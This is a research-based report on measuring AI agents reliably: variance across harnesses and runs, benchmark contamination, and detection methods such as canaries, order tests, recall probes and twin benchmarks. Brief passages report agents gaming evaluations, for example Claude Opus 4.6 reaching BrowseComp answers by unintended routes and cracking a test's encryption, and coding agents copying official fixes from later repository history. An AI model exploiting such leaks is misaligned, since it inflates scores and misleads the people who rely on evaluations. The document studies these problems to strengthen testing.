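A student's essay grade depends on the student, the question, the grader and luck. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation in grades. Educational testers can use the estimates to decide how to spend a limited testing budget. For AI systems, the corresponding sources of variation are models, tasks, harnesses and runs.

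The tester first runs a crossed experiment, in which every model attempts every task several times in every harness. The tester then estimates the variance due to each source of variation and to interactions between them, such as when one model does unusually well in one harness.

| Source of variation | Changes model A's score | Changes the gap between A and B in a shared test | How to reduce it |
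| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some harnesses are better for every model | Yes | No | More harnesses |
| Some harnesses suit one model | Yes | Yes | More harnesses |
| Some tasks are harder for every model | Yes | No | More tasks |
| Some tasks suit one model | Yes | Yes | More tasks |
| Luck on a run | Yes | Yes | More runs |

A small pilot can estimate how much scores vary between harnesses. Suppose model A attempts the same 400 tasks five times in each of four harnesses, and its average scores are 56%, 61%, 62% and 66%. The variance of these four averages is 16.9, but some of that comes from random variation between runs. If single runs in one harness have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this random variation contributes 1.5²/5 = 0.45 to the variance of a five-run average. Subtracting it leaves an estimated variance between harnesses of about 16.5, which is a standard deviation of about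 4 points.

For h harnesses with r runs in each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(σ²_H/h + σ²_R/(h × r))

where σ_H is the standard deviation between harnesses and σ_R is the standard deviation between runs. With values of 4 and 1.5 points, the main options are:

- Ten runs in one harness: √(16 + 2.25/10) = 4.0 points
- One run in each of four harnesses: √(16/4 + 2.25/4) = 2.1 points

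The second design halves the error with fewer than half as many runs. More runs in a single harness could not reduce the error below 4 points, because they all share whatever advantage or disadvantage that harness gives the model. These are errors in benchmark accuracy only, so they leave out the uncertainty from sampling tasks.

The best design depends on the claim. A company that will only ever use one harness can ignore the variance between harnesses, and ten runs leave an error of 1.5/√10 = 0.5 points. Someone who wants to compare models can ignore any effect that is the same for both. Suppose 12 of the 16 units of harness variance are shared by all models and 4 are specific to each model. With ten runs per model in one shared harness, the standard error of the gap between A and B is √(2 × (4 + 0.225)) = 2.9 points. With one run per model in each of four shared harnesses, it is √(2 ×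 (4 + 2.25)/4) = 1.8. If A had ten runs in one harness and B had ten in another, it would be 5.7, far too large to interpret a four-point gap.

The weak point is the estimate of harness variance. If harness scores are normally distributed, results from four harnesses are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. There is also no complete list of harnesses to sample from at random, so testers have to say which kinds of harness their result covers.

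Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They had 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, counting different levels of reasoning effort as different models. Their measure of how reliably a benchmark ranks models is

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/t + σ²_MH/h + σ²_E/(t × h))

Here σ²_M is the variance of the models' underlying ability, σ²_MT and σ²_MH are the variances of that ability's interactions with tasks and harnesses, and σ²_E is the remaining variance, including luck. There are t tasks and h harnesses. A value of 1 means that the ranking is free of error. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. If σ²_M is 25 and σ²_MH is 4, the value for a benchmark with one harness can't exceed 25/29 = 0.86, however many tasks it has. With four harnesses the limit is 25/26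 = 0.96.

The benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and harness very reliably, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. Reliability was lower for the underlying models, at 0.15 to 0.84. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised model reliability by at most 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models, with results from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.00 to 0.58.

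Spreading tasks over several benchmarks supports a claim about agent work in general better than taking them all from one. With the same number of tasks, projected reliability rose from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running all nine in full.

### What to record

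A reader can't tell which of these effects are in a score unless the testers publish the conditions. The network asks evaluators to keep complete logs and record the settings behind them. Combining its advice with the experiments above gives the following list:

| Condition | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Exact version, provider, test dates and whether safeguards were on |
| Request | Full prompt, including instructions added by the harness |
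| Harness | Name, code version, tools and internet access |
| Budget | Limits on time, tokens and steps; reasoning effort; how often the model reached a limit |
| Attempts | Number of runs, retries within each run and the rule for combining them |
| Hardware | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power; number of crashes |
| Grader | Scoring rule, or the judge model and its prompt; agreement with human graders |
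| Tuning | Settings tried for each model and the tasks used to choose among them |
| Awareness | How often the model mentioned being in a test |

The dates matter because providers sometimes change the model behind a name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found. Testers should also say how they counted crashes. If 23 of model A's 152 failures were crashes, its score is 62% when crashes count as failures and 248/377, or 66%, when they are excluded. The second figure is probably too high, since most of the crashed attempts in Anthropic's experiment would have failed anyway. If one developer excludes crashes and another counts them, that difference alone could produce a gap as large as the one between models A and B.

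## Keeping test material apart from training material

A benchmark score is poor evidence of how a model will perform on new tasks if the model had help with the test tasks. Suppose one of the 400 bug-fixing tasks comes from a calendar library that crashes on February 29. A model could get help with that bug in five ways, and a defence against one may not prevent the others.

### Five routes to the answer

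The simplest way for test material to reach a model is as a copy of the task in its training data. The calendar library is public, so a developer that collects code from the web may pick up the repaired version and the discussion of the bug. Copies can remain even when developers try to remove them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. One dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error.

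A model can also learn the answer from training material that expresses it differently. A German blog post might explain the February 29 crash, or someone might have translated the repaired library into another programming language. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's early training data and all of its later training data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, because the language model that judged the matches missed some that people had identified.

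Training material is harder to classify when it is closely related to a test item and comes from the same source. For example, the calendar library's maintainers may have fixed another bug, in its handling of the last day of the month, by changing the same function. Training on that fix would not give the model the answer to the February 29 bug, but it would show how this code tends to fail and how its maintainers prefer to fix it.

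A model can be trained on a benchmark's task format regardless of when the test items were written. For example, a developer could train a model on 50,000 other GitHub bugs in the benchmark's format. The model might become a better programmer, or it might mainly get better at guessing what hidden tests check. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, its scores also rose on the other half, but not on a related set of detective puzzles. The comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles before this training.

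Developers' usual checks would not catch training tasks that serve as practice for a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, to find copies and close paraphrases. A training set could pass that check even if every task in it were practice for Terminal-Bench.

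The fifth route is available only during the test, when the model can find the repair by searching the web for the crash or looking through the library's later history.

Training on a copy or paraphrase of a test problem invalidates any claim about bugs the model hasn't seen. Training on related material or practicing the test's format undermines only some claims. The maintainers of the calendar library would benefit from a model that already knows their code, so a test for them can fairly include that advantage. A company with private code wouldn't benefit, so the same score would overstate the model's performance on its code. Practice on the format does little harm to a claim about fixing bugs with clear reports and hidden tests, but it weakens the claim that a model is better at software maintenance.

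### Why a random split is not enough

Ecologists have studied the problem of close relatives in detail because their data contain many of them. To test a model, they usually hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the part they held back. If they choose that part at random, observations from neighbouring places or the same animal end up in both parts. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) showed in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* that this makes prediction errors look too small.

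One case study used satellite tracking of 43 female elk in Alberta. The model used landscape features to predict which places elk would visit. Under a random split, every elk supplied positions for both fitting and testing, and the model's performance looked outstanding. When the researchers put all of each elk's positions in either the fitting set or the test set, the model did worse on average and its results varied much more. Also keeping elk with overlapping home ranges together made no further difference, which suggests that the individual animal was the right unit for splitting the data.

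To check whether the larger error estimates were more accurate, Roberts and colleagues also simulated 100 landscapes, where they could find the true error by using a model from one landscape to predict the other 99. Random splits underestimated the error. Splitting by block, which kept whole patches of land together, came much closer to the true value, but the patches had to be considerably larger than the distance over which errors resembled each other.

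The same thing would happen with the bug-fixing benchmark, which has ten bugs from each of 40 repositories. If a developer trains on 320 of the bugs and tests on 80 chosen at random, a given test bug has less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming from a repository with no bugs in the training set. If the model fixes 70% of bugs in repositories it trained on and 50% in new ones, the random split will give a score of about 70%, while holding out eight whole repositories will give about 50%. A company with private code needs the second figure, even though it is noisier because it comes from only eight repositories.

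The right block depends on what the claim treats as new:

- Repositories may not be separate enough if some are copies of others, in which case all the copies belong on one side.
- Authors matter if the same programmers work on several repositories and the claim is about code by other people.
- Patients matter in medicine. If a hospital has five scans of each patient, all five belong on one side, or the model may do well by recognizing the patient. A claim about new hospitals requires holding out whole hospitals.

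Blocks can also make a model look worse than it is. Roberts and colleagues warn that holding out a whole region may remove every example of some climate from the training data, so the model has to predict conditions that were not in its training data. If all the numerical software were in the eight test repositories, the 50% would partly measure how well the model handles an unfamiliar kind of program, which is useful only if the claim covers unfamiliar kinds.

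A benchmark builder can't split the training data of someone else's language model, but can choose repositories that the model's developer never had, such as private ones. When publishing some tasks for practice and keeping others for the test, the builder can also put all tasks from the same repository in the same group.

### Leakage across the sciences

Scientists who use machine learning often call this loss of independence "data leakage". In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest count on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, from May 2024, was 648 papers in 30 fields.

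One review of research on predicting court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while a review in software engineering found information from the future in 11 of 58. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined four prominent papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Some had filled gaps in the data using the training and test sets together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

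The 648 papers are not a random sample of science, so they don't show how common leakage is. The count also uses a broad definition that includes test data from the wrong population, which this report treats as a task selection problem. But it covers only papers that someone has checked, and its compilers suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that it is a vast underestimate. The list also includes ecology, despite that field's work on blocks. In *Data leakage jeopardizes ecological applications of machine learning*, Stock, Gregr and Chan (2023) want ecologists to fill in a standard sheet for each model to help reviewers spot leakage.

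### Answers found during the test

Agents that can search the web often come across the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that pointed to the benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that also gave the answer. The agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam.

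It is less clear how much finding benchmark pages online raises an agent's scores. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches found no benchmark pages (20.8%). On MedMCQA, however, the agent scored higher on the questions where it found no such pages than on the full set, perhaps because it searches longer when a question is hard. An agent that finds an answer online might also have solved the question without it. Anthropic found 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still right.

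Coding agents can sometimes find the answers without the web. A repository usually comes with its full history, and a careless benchmark builder may leave in the changes that programmers made after the bug. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found later changes, including the official fixes, in the public files for SWE-Bench Pro. Removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4 by 3.3 points, but made little difference to many other models, which rarely looked at them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same flaw in a multilingual version of SWE-bench, where the clean-up covered only the Python repositories. Removing the later history there lowered Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. In both benchmarks, these differences are large enough to change a ranking.

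Deciding how much version history to remove is harder. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history of a program for cleaning up web pages, found a fix that made the same change, and copied it almost line for line. When a bug reappears, such a fix can be older than the bug itself, so the researchers' standard setup deletes all the history. Deleting only the later changes is closer to real conditions, though, because a working programmer could have consulted the older ones.

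Stricter rules also block legitimate work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access and the commands that display a repository's history. If those commands can't be disabled, any successful run that used one counts as a failure. The paper accepts that some bug reports link to pages the agent would need to read but can't open.

### What the defences cost

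| Defence | What it can prevent | Cost or gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret tasks | Copies, paraphrases and online answers | Outsiders can't check the tasks; public relatives remain |
| Tests run by a third party | The same, and developers seeing the tasks | Someone has to pay for and run the tests, and developers have to take part |
| Marker strings | Accidental training on a marked file | Almost free, but depends on developers' cooperation |
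| Encrypted files | Accidental collection of readable tasks | Slightly awkward to use; useless against anyone with the key |
| Newly written tasks | Copies and paraphrases, until the tasks spread | Specialists' time; invented bugs may be unrealistic |
| Tasks dated after training | The same | Few tasks, which soon need replacing |

Benchmark builders need such defences because developers' own filters miss so much test material. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filtering methods to the semantic duplicates they had found. For CodeForces, the best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%.

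Test tasks are hard to keep secret once testing begins. A tester who uses a company's online service to test its model must send the company the tasks and trust it not to keep them. A third party that holds both the tasks and the model avoids this problem. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that works this way, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), data owners contribute unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. NIST protects both the data and the models under the US government's rules for sensitive but unclassified information.

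AITE began with three tests of models that interpret images. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests cover the control of quantum devices (641 trials), human genetic variants (10,000) and public-safety emergencies (3,000). At launch, AITE had results for only one example model. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, since independence from training data does not make three tests representative.

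A marker string, or canary, is a unique run of characters that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find and exclude those files. The builders of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularized the idea, and many later benchmarks copied their string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if developers know about the string and act on it. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, and Google uses other methods to filter out benchmarks. A model may have learned the string without training on the tasks, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing.

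Markers can also help detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same string in its public files and in every task of its private set. It treats a model's output of that string as a possible sign that the private set has leaked, provided the model's developers never had access to the public files. That lack of access would be hard to establish for most models, and a separate string for the private set would give much clearer evidence of a leak.

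Encrypting test tasks keeps web crawlers from accidentally collecting them in readable form, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* shows that encryption offers little protection when the key is also public.

Test tasks can be drawn from after the end of a model's training, but that date is often uncertain. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and may add material from after the cutoff in the final stages of training. The release date is a firmer limit, provided that nobody updates the model or its standing instructions afterwards. The bug-fixing benchmark would therefore use bugs whose repairs appeared after both models were released, though the models' training data could still include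 similar, older bugs.

### Forecasting as the strictest case

Forecasting tests are especially easy to spoil, because text written after an event can reveal the outcome without mentioning the test question. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is given a 2021 statement by the US central bank and predicts that inflation is about to rise. If the model's training data includes commentary from 2022, the prediction may come from reports that inflation rose rather than from the statement.

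Even a faint memory of what happened greatly improves a model's forecasting score. Researchers often score a forecast by the square of its error. If a model with no memory of an event would have given it a 40% chance, and the event happened, the squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of its squared error.

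Live questions avoid the problem because their answers don't exist yet. Paleka and colleagues call this approach the gold standard, but testers may wait months or years for the outcomes. Most researchers therefore run backtests, in which a model must predict past events using only what people knew at the time. The outcomes can leak into a backtest in several ways.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers in a backtest. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by similar logic. They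 recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

Questions written from news reports after the events have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such patterns.

Search engines also leak later information, even when the tester restricts results to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo with a limit of September 2024 and found a page dated January 2024 about the Nobel Peace Prize it won that October. Pages can change while keeping their original date. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute,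 which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Testers can search a fixed archive with an older or simpler search method, although this may find less of what a forecaster needs.

A model can still get outside help on a forecasting question whose outcome is unknown. Many of these questions come from prediction markets, where the crowd's current forecast is public, and a model that copies that forecast will appear to match human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast.

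A model can do worse on later questions even if the earlier ones did not leak into its training data. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after the models' cutoff dates, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because their general knowledge was less outdated for those questions.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping tasks secret also hides their faults. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and FutureHouse could find the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam, only because they could read the tasks and answers. If these had been secret, most readers would have assumed that the models failed because the tasks were hard.

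Keeping test tasks secret probably matters more for comparing models than for measuring one model's ability. Broken tasks tend to lower every model's score, though not always equally, whereas a leak can raise the score of just one model. Undetected faults in the tasks can undermine a claim such as "model A fixes 62% of bugs like these" as much as a leak can.

A builder can get some of the benefits of both publishing and secrecy by publishing the tasks from 10 of the 40 repositories and keeping the other 30 secret. Outsiders could then look for unfair tests in the public tasks, and independent auditors could check a random sample of the secret ones in confidence. When the builder replaced the secret tasks, it could publish the old ones so that critics could check past scores. The builder should choose the 10 repositories at random and before correcting any faults. Otherwise, the public tasks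 may have fewer faults than the secret ones, and outsiders would judge the whole test too favorably.

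## Finding out whether a model has seen the test

Most widely used benchmarks are public, so anyone judging a score has to work out whether the tasks were in the model's training data. The available methods depend on access. A developer can search its own training data. Outsiders can sometimes get the probabilities a model assigns to words, but often they get only its answers. These methods can detect signs of exposure, but finding out how much exposure raised the score takes a separate calculation.

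### Searching the training data

Developers usually search for runs of words that appear in both a test task and a training document. This method mostly misses paraphrases and translations, so some developers also search for passages with similar meanings.

A match between the test and the training data may be a false alarm. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, which overlaps with any training data that include Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers are absent. In the bug-fixing benchmark, the old code of every public repository would also match, though only the repair reveals the answer.

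A check can also miss a leak if it compares only part of the test with the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* left the reference answers out of its check, so it could miss a training task that revealed an answer without repeating the question.

Developers then need a rule for what to remove. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the developers of the open model Tulu 3 drop a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. On a benchmark of 400 tasks, 2% is eight tasks. A model that would have solved 58% of those eight anyway gains at most 3.4 tasks, or 0.84 percentage points. But ten datasets that each leaked a different eight tasks would all be kept, and together they could add 8.4 points.

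### Measuring how predictable the test is

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text raises the probability the model gives that text. An unusually high probability for a test's text may therefore mean that the model was trained on it. It may also mean that the text is easy to predict, which is the main source of false alarms.

Several detectors try to distinguish text a model has seen from text it hasn't. The zlib method compares the probabilities the model assigns to a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Min-K% uses only the probabilities of the least probable tokens. CoDeC adds other passages from the same dataset to the prompt. These passages help the model predict text it hasn't seen, but help little, or may even interfere, if it has memorized the text.

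*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compares these detectors on 11 open models with known training data. It also introduces a version of CoDeC for outsiders who can't see the model's probabilities. This version prompts the model for the next token at 16 places in each document, with and without the extra passages, and records whether the model gets it right. The AUC in the table measures how well each detector separates seen datasets from unseen ones (guessing would give 0.5).

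| Detector | Needs probabilities | AUC | Seen datasets caught, at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain probability | Yes | 0.585 | 12% |
| Min-K% | Yes | 0.599 | 13% |
| zlib | Yes | 0.759 | 15% |
| CoDeC | Yes | 0.961 | 70% |
| Next-token version | No | 0.952 | 89% |

The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the best detectors may partly be recognizing newer text.

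The next-token version did not work on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the researchers expected them to have seen scored close to material from 2026. This is partly because a strong model already predicts most tokens correctly, so the extra passages change few of its predictions. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

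Later training may also weaken the signal. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work in which training on human feedback erased the probability patterns that detectors rely on. Lau and colleagues saw little change after further training in four of the five open models they checked, so the effect probably depends on the detector and the kind of training.

### Testing for the published order

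If a benchmark's tasks are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. A model that trained on the file may find the published order more probable. Oren and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. The simplest version shuffles the tasks m times and counts the number of shuffles, b, that the model finds more probable than the published order. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model has not seen the file, is

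p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Reaching a p of one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into groups of tasks, compare the published order of each group with the average of its shuffles, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

Unlike the other detectors, this test has a known rate of false alarms, but only if the published order is random, and often it isn't. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the files in MMLU because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model but one. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model could assign its order a higher probability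 than a shuffled one without having seen the file. A benchmark builder can prevent this by shuffling the tasks before publication and saying so.

The test misses benchmarks that appear only a few times in the training data. Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmarks. They detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection required about four copies. The test also can't detect paraphrases, or tasks that appeared separately in the training data rather than together in one file. The bug-fixing tasks would probably appear separately, because they are spread across 40 repositories.

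### Asking the model to recall a task

A tester who can see only a model's answers can ask the model to recite a task or its solution. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, tests and official fix, and 15 turns to vary its approach. After each turn, another model judged how much task-specific information the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

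All three models reproduced parts of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the official fix, including a check for a missing password that the prompt had not mentioned.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another task and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word.
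- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID. It gave details of the description and the official fix, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames.

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained so little. The Claude example is weaker because the official fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so those lines are also in the old code that every model receives during the test. More generally, the answer to a recall prompt may come from the prompt itself, from a sensible guess, or from knowing the current version of a public library.

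A model may have seen a task even if it can't recite it. In the comparison by Lau and colleagues, measuring how much of a text a model could continue word for word gave an AUC of only 0.73.

OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model recalled, or estimate how much recall had raised their scores. It could not have estimated the increase from recall alone, because a model may remember the fix for a bug that it could have fixed anyway. The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete official fix. Ganhotra notes that when developers later launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they still reported their SWE-Bench Pro scores but added warnings about memorization.

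### Writing a twin of the test

A tester can also write new tasks that match the old ones as closely as possible and see whether the model does worse on them. The best-known example is GSM1k, which is modelled on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

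A twin that is harder than the original would produce a false alarm, so they checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the twin was no harder.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both.

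Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), so partial memorization is a likely cause. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop does not mean that a model has only memorized answers.

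The order test had found no sign that Mistral-7B was trained on GSM8K (p = 0.51). The two results are compatible, because a model can be trained on rewritten problems or on many similar ones without being trained on the published file. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single method covers every kind of contamination. It recommends that audits report what the tester could access, what data the tester used to calibrate the detector, and how often the detector gives false alarms.

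### Working out how far the score rose

Suppose a model saw 30% of a benchmark's tasks in training. It solves 95% of those and 55% of the rest. Its score is

0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 55 = 28.5 + 38.5 = 67%

If the model would have solved 55% of the seen tasks without having seen them, exposure added 12 points to its score. But the seen tasks may be easier than the others, for instance because simple bugs in popular software get more discussion online. If the model would have solved 75% of them without exposure, its score would have been 61%, so exposure added only 6 points.

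The same problem affects studies that compare tasks by their similarity to training data. Ganhotra cites work on two sets of short programming exercises in which models did 32% to 62.5% better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar. Some of that gap may be because common exercises are easier.

A tester can check whether a model has seen the test, without knowing which tasks it saw, by comparing it with a second model on old and new tasks. The second model must be known not to have seen the benchmark, for example because it is older than the benchmark. The new tasks are bugs that programmers fixed after both models were released.

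| | Old tasks | New tasks | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect model | 67% | 53% | 14 points |
| Clean model | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

The clean model's drop suggests the new tasks are about 2 points harder, which leaves 12 points of the suspect model's drop unexplained.

Attributing those 12 points to exposure assumes that without exposure both models would have dropped by the same amount. That assumption could be wrong if the suspect model is weaker at a kind of bug that is more common among the new tasks, or if its knowledge of software libraries is more out of date. Using several clean models gives some idea of the risk. If three of them dropped by 0, 2 and 6 points, the unexplained part of the suspect model's drop would be between 8 and 14 points.

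The 12-point estimate is also subject to chance. With 400 old and 400 new tasks, its standard error is about 4.9 points if the four scores are treated as independent, so exposure could plausibly have added anything from 2 to 22 points. The true margin of error is probably smaller, since both models attempt the same tasks.

An experimenter can avoid the assumption by deciding at random which tasks a model sees. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each. A secret key determined the right answer to each task, so a model without the key could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving one the keys to half of the tasks and the other the keys to the other half, so exactly one copy had seen the answer to each task.

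Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25%. Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed the gain, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh restructured them. The gain varied across models and tasks without an obvious pattern. On database queries, Gemma 4 31B gained more than three times as much as Mistral 7B, but on Python tasks Mistral gained more. Nobody can therefore correct published scores by subtracting a standard amount. Singh's figures are also a poor guide to real benchmarks, because models can solve many real benchmark tasks without help, and because Singh included each answer 64 times in the training data and applied the added training at less than half strength.

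### Exposure can fade

A model can lose the advantage of having seen a test if it then trains on enough other text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training data of small language models and compared the models' accuracy on those questions and on similar ones they had left out. They measured the amount of training against the Chinchilla rule, a guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

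At that amount, including four copies of each question in the training data raised the accuracy of a model with 774 million parameters from 49% to 65%. But many recent models train on more than ten times as much text as the rule suggests. When a model with 124 million parameters trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of each question spread through the data had no detectable effect. In another run, the researchers inserted the questions early, and the model eventually lost all advantage, even on questions that had appeared 144 times.

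Something similar happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Including four copies of several benchmarks in its training data raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Finding a test task in the training data is therefore weak evidence of an inflated score if the model saw it early and only a few times. However, forgetting required fresh text, and some of the advantage persisted when the model trained repeatedly on the same data. Questions that recurred throughout training had the largest effect. With the same amount of training text, four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. Tasks that appear in the last stages of training are probably the most worrying, since little text follows them.

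### Practice on the test's format

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to include more test-like material in early training. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

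This practice can change rankings. Qwen 1.5 models had seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar amounts of compute, but after all three families received the same fine-tuning, none clearly outperformed the others.

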